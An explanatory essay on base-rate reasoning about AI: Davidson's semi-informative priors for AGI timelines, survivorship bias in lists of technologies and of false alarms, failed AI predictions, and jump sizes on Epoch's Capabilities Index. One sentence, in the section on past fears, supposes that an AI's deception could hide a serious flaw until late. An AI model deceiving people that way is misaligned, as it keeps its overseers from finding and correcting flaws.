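Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used base rates to estimate when researchers will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone could reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and had since heard only how much effort was going into it and that AGI hadn't arrived. This deliberately leaves out evidence about how close researchers are.

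Davidson treated each year of AGI research as a trial that could succeed or fail. Pierre-Simon Laplace had proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its past record alone, such as the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow given only that it has risen every day so far. After 64 failed years, the rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is far too optimistic for an ambitious research project.

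Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, 1/N, and used reference classes to choose N. In the simplest version of his model, the result after n failed years is:

chance of AGI in the next k years = k ÷ (N − 1 + n + k)

If N is 300, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. Davidson considered four reference classes:

| Reference class | Where the members came from | First-year chance | AGI by 2036 |
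|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible goals of a serious scientific field | 11 successes that he listed | 1/3,000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
| Important technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | He assumed there were ten | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Below 8.9%, perhaps below 4.2% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | He assumed there had been two | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
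| Notable mathematical conjectures | A collection by AI Impacts, not explicitly selected for difficulty | About 1/170 | 6.4% |

Only the conjectures come from anything like a survey, and Davidson considered them the least informative class because proving a theorem probably isn't much like building AGI. He considered the goals of scientific fields the most informative class, but it has the widest range. He said he chose the four classes because he could get a somewhat meaningful number out of each, not because they were the most relevant.

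Reviewers of Davidson's work suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and cheaply turning lead into gold. Most ambitions in that class remain unachieved, although it also includes flying to the moon. Davidson didn't calculate a first-year chance from this class, but it would presumably be much lower than one based on a list of scientific triumphs.

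### Eleven successes

The supplement *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists the triumphs, which include the atom bomb, antibiotics, the periodic table, the structure and workings of DNA, and the moon landing. They took an average of 78 years to complete. Taken at face value, this suggests a first-year chance of success between 1/100 and 1/50.

The 78-year figure depends on the start and end dates chosen for each technology. For solar power, the supplement's period runs 136 years, from the first panel in 1881 to 2017, when solar panels supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity. It would be 77 years if it ended with the first practical use, on a satellite in 1958. For steam, the period runs from 1712, when an engine was already on sale, to 1860, when steam supplied 80% of power in the United States. The steam period measures how long a working machine took to spread, whereas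 the question about AGI is how long it will take to build one.

It's also doubtful whether steam belongs in a class of goals that a field was explicitly trying to reach, since nobody in 1712 was trying to power American industry. The supplement acknowledges a related problem, that explicit goals may succeed less often than open-ended exploration.

Davidson also admitted that he had picked the examples because they succeeded and had left out many failed projects. To allow for this, he divided the first-year chance by three in his conservative estimate. That amounts to assuming two years of fruitless research for every year spent on a project that eventually succeeded. He didn't count failed projects, so the three is a judgment. If the ratio had been nine to one, he would have had to divide by ten.

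He thought his definition of a trial also slightly reduced the bias. A year counts as a trial only if a serious field is making a sustained effort, and researchers probably wouldn't keep that up for decades if the goal were hopeless. He was right not to rely on this much, since alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold.

### Counting researchers instead of years

The estimate also depends on how trials are counted. Davidson ran the model with trials based on growth in researcher-years, and again with trials based on growth in the computing power used to develop AI. Both were growing fast, so these methods count many more trials before 2036 than counting calendar years does. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. He combined these, left some probability for AGI being impossible, and arrived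 at about 8% overall, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

Recent events barely change the model's estimate. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version with N at 300 gives 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6%, for the following ten years. This is lower than the original 4.2% almost entirely because less time is left before 2036. The calculation doesn't include anything language models have learned to do since 2020. Davidson intended the result as a starting point to be updated with other evidence, and said its near-term predictions were too high because AI systems then were nowhere near AGI. That objection has weakened as AI systems have improved, so someone using his method now might reasonably adjust the result upwards.

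### Technologies that transformed the economy

Davidson's class of transformative technologies matters to people who expect AI to have large economic effects, but it is tiny, and he conceded that perhaps no past development has had an impact comparable to AGI's. If his upper limit scales with the number of past events, counting one event instead of two would lower it from 1/130 to 1/260 and lower the limit for 2036 from 7.7% to 4.7%. Counting four would raise the 2036 limit to 11%.

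Economists have compiled longer lists of general purpose technologies, which are defined more loosely as technologies that spread through much of the economy and have many uses, such as the steam engine or electricity. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar drew up a well-known list, and people who expect AI to transform the economy often describe it as the next entry.

The objection is that a technology qualifies for the list only after it has spread through the economy. Every technology on the list therefore had large economic effects, and this would be true even if only one promising candidate in ten ever had them. Suppose experts had expected 40 technologies to transform the economy and 10 did. A historian would list those 10, and a reader who placed AI among them would conclude that its success was practically certain, even though only one in four similar expectations had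 proved correct.

Such a list can still show roughly how often these technologies arrive, and how long the successful ones took to affect productivity. Both are useful to someone who has other reasons to believe that AI will succeed. To estimate whether it will, they would need a list of candidates made before the outcomes were known, like Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for the year 2000.

### Were past fears exaggerated?

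Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun have applied a different base rate, for how often people are wrong to fear a new technology. In a public debate, LeCun cited Socrates, who thought that writing would ruin people's memories, and the old belief that train passengers wouldn't be able to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. A critic reconstructed the argument like this:

1. People usually overestimate the risks of new technologies.
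2. AI is a new technology.
3. So people probably overestimate the risks of AI.

The weak point is the evidence for the first premise. Fire, writing, printing, trains and computers all turned out to be safe enough to keep using. People also correctly warned that airships were too dangerous for mass transport, and correctly warned about certain pesticides and food additives, but the list includes none of these technologies. LeCun also referred to a website that collects old newspaper warnings that proved mistaken. Because the site includes only mistaken warnings, it can't show what share of all warnings were mistaken.

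The evidence therefore supports only a narrower premise, that people overestimate the risks of technologies that turn out to be safe. This applies to AI only if AI turns out to be safe, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

A commenter replied that these technologies weren't safe at first. Fires have often escaped from engines and burned all kinds of vehicles. Engineers responded with firewalls and fire suppression systems, which even fighter jets carry despite the extra weight. On this view, people made dangerous technologies safe by correcting them repeatedly, and could do the same with AI.

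This argument is better because it explains why a feared technology might become safe. But it changes the population from technologies that people feared to technologies whose early failures people noticed and survived. The main dispute is whether AI belongs in that population. The commenter accepted that deception would be a problem, because people might not discover a serious flaw until late. The critic answered that one could just as easily start from airships, which people never made safe enough, and conclude that AI is probably unsafe too.

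Even a complete list of warnings and outcomes would be hard to score. If experts warn of a 10% chance of disaster from each of ten technologies, and nine prove harmless, their estimate matched the outcome, but a list of false alarms would include nine of their warnings. Some technologies may also have become safe because people took the warnings seriously.

### Failed predictions of AI

Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction of it whose date has passed must have failed, however good the forecasters were. A prediction that will come true in 2040 can't yet count as a success. This weakens the argument, which people sometimes make, that forecasts of human-level AI should be dismissed because earlier ones failed.

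The researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that failed predictions had much the same distribution of lengths as all predictions, and inferred that recent predictions were likely to be wrong in similar ways. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that the predictions that have already failed are unusual in other ways.

To see why this doesn't follow, suppose that three people made predictions in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000. Each time, one said that AI was 10 years away, another said 20 and another said 30. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2010, the record looks like this:

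| Length of prediction | All predictions | Known to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 | 3 |
| 20 years | 3 | 2 |
| 30 years | 3 | 1 |

The failed predictions mostly have short horizons, even though people predicted the same way each time. The whole collection would have the same mix as the failures only if nine people in 2010 made six 10-year predictions, three 20-year ones and no 30-year ones. So if failed predictions look like all predictions, people have probably changed how they predict, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

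The bias would be small if predictions were short compared with the gaps between them, but both were around 20 years in the collection they used. AI Impacts then compared predictions from before and after 2000 directly and found them very similar. If the methods behind the old predictions were poor, this similarity counts somewhat against the new ones. So Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion may be partly right, even though their comparison didn't support it.

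Whose predictions survive also matters. The collection consists of public statements, and the six from before 1980 all gave AI less than 30 years. In an early survey by Donald Michie, however, the median answer from 63 respondents was 50 years, longer than in most modern surveys. That median is rough, because the survey seems to have offered no options between 20 and 50 years. Still, optimists were probably more inclined to make public statements, or people were more inclined to preserve them.

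### AI, deep learning or language models?

These arguments are all about "AI", but they don't all need the same unit of analysis. AI as a field dates from 1956. It lost favour in the 1970s and again around 1990, and recovered both times, so a survey of faded technologies in 1975 or 1990 could have included it. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, took over much of the field after about 2012. Large language models are a more recent branch, and went from research to everyday use within a few years.

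This choice largely determines the answer to whether AI will fade. The field as a whole is evidence that a technology can disappoint people and recover. Language models already have many users, so a base rate that includes inventions that never reached the market is a poor guide to their future. That rate could still be relevant to a product someone hopes to build with them.

For arrival dates, the choice may matter much less. Davidson usually counted failed years from 1956, but also tried 2000, because around then the computing power needed to run a human brain became affordable. His formula gives these chances of AGI between 2021 and 2036 (2012 is an extra start date, for deep learning):

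| Research begins to count in | First-year chance 1/300 | 1/100 | 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 4.2% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 2000 | 4.8% | 12% | 19% |
| 2012 | 5.0% | 13% | 22% |

If success in any given year seemed very unlikely from the start, decades of failure are unsurprising, and leaving them out changes the estimate little. If success seemed fairly likely, those failures are strong evidence that the problem is hard, and leaving them out nearly doubles the estimate. Someone who starts counting in 2012 has to argue that earlier researchers weren't seriously attempting the same thing, perhaps because their computers were too weak.

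When a surveyor estimates how often sudden progress occurs, the unit of analysis determines which records they can use. Besides chess programs, the AI Impacts investigation included one other AI case, image recognition, and found no discontinuity of more than ten years there either. That case concerned AlexNet, a neural network whose success in 2012 helped start the boom in deep learning. Chess programs and image classifiers provide little evidence about language models, which have their own records.

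### Measuring jumps on Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the best current record for language models. Epoch AI introduced it in October 2025 because models were reaching the top of the scale on individual benchmarks, which made the best models hard to compare. The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model.

In the table that Epoch AI compiled from data of 1 September 2026, the highest score is 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. The best scores had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September with a score of 167. Taking 162.5 as the last value, AI Impacts' formula gives:

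(167 − 162.5) ÷ 14 − 86 ÷ 365 = 0.09 years

GPT-6 Astra was therefore about a month ahead of the expected date. Assuming progress of 15 points a year, it was a little over three weeks early. If its score was 166, as in Lee's article, it was within a week of the expected date.

Differences this small are well within the margin of error. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 points in an earlier edition of the table and 153.1 in the September edition, a change equal to more than three weeks of progress. The 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress. The rate of progress is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, last updated in December 2025, put it at 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18.

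There were bigger jumps earlier in the record. The table below applies AI Impacts' method to two of them, using the average rate of progress since GPT-4 in March 2023:

| Model | Previous best | New score | Past progress per year | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 126.5 | 127.6 | 0.3 points | 3.2 years |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 130.0 | 136.6 | 3.0 points | 2.0 years |
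| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 162.5 | 167 | 14 points | 0.1 years |

The second case, o1-mini, looks like a real change. It was one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the best scores rose faster from then on. GPT-4 Turbo gained only about one point. It appears to be more than three years early because the record had risen by just 0.3 points in almost a year after GPT-4. The scores are so uncertain that this 0.3 could easily be an error, and AI Impacts would probably not have called the jump robust.

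GPT-4 itself may have been a larger jump than any of these, but the calculation can't show it. Epoch AI considers GPT-4 the first truly frontier model in the data it used, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with.

### What would ten years early mean?

These jumps, like those in METR's time horizons, fall far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. To reach it, GPT-6 Astra would have needed about 306 points, 143 more than Claude Fable 5. Only 108 points separate Claude Fable 5 from the weakest model in the table. A ten-year discontinuity would therefore have to exceed the entire range of model scores since 2023, so we learn very little from its absence.

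A jump of one year would already be serious. It would be 14 points, more than the best models gained between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 ten months later. A regulator that needed a year to prepare for a new ability would have no time left. But a one-year threshold would make jumps look much more common, so the resulting rate would not be fairly comparable with AI Impacts' 32%.

Individual benchmarks have a further problem because their scores stop at 100%. Suppose the best score rises from 10% to 40% in a year. If a perfect model appeared the next day, it would be only 60 ÷ 30 = 2 years early. But suppose the best score on a harder benchmark rises from 0% to 1% in its first year, and a new model then gets 30%. That model is 29 years early. So the ten-year threshold can be impossible to reach on one benchmark and easy on another, depending mostly on how hard the questions were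 at the start.

A surveyor could instead set the threshold in advance, based on how much warning people need, and require several earlier scores before estimating a trend. An index helps with the 100% limit, but a smooth index can still hide a jump in something more specific. AI Impacts was also interested in quantities such as the share of the world's wealth that one organisation controls, and these could change abruptly while benchmark scores rose steadily.

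The records also depend on which models the public can see. METR assessed Anthropic's progress in November 2026 using the company's own version of the index. According to Globaia, METR's estimate of the trend was higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. If a company held back its best models for a year and then released the latest one, the public record would show a jump of about a year's progress, even if progress inside the company had been steady.
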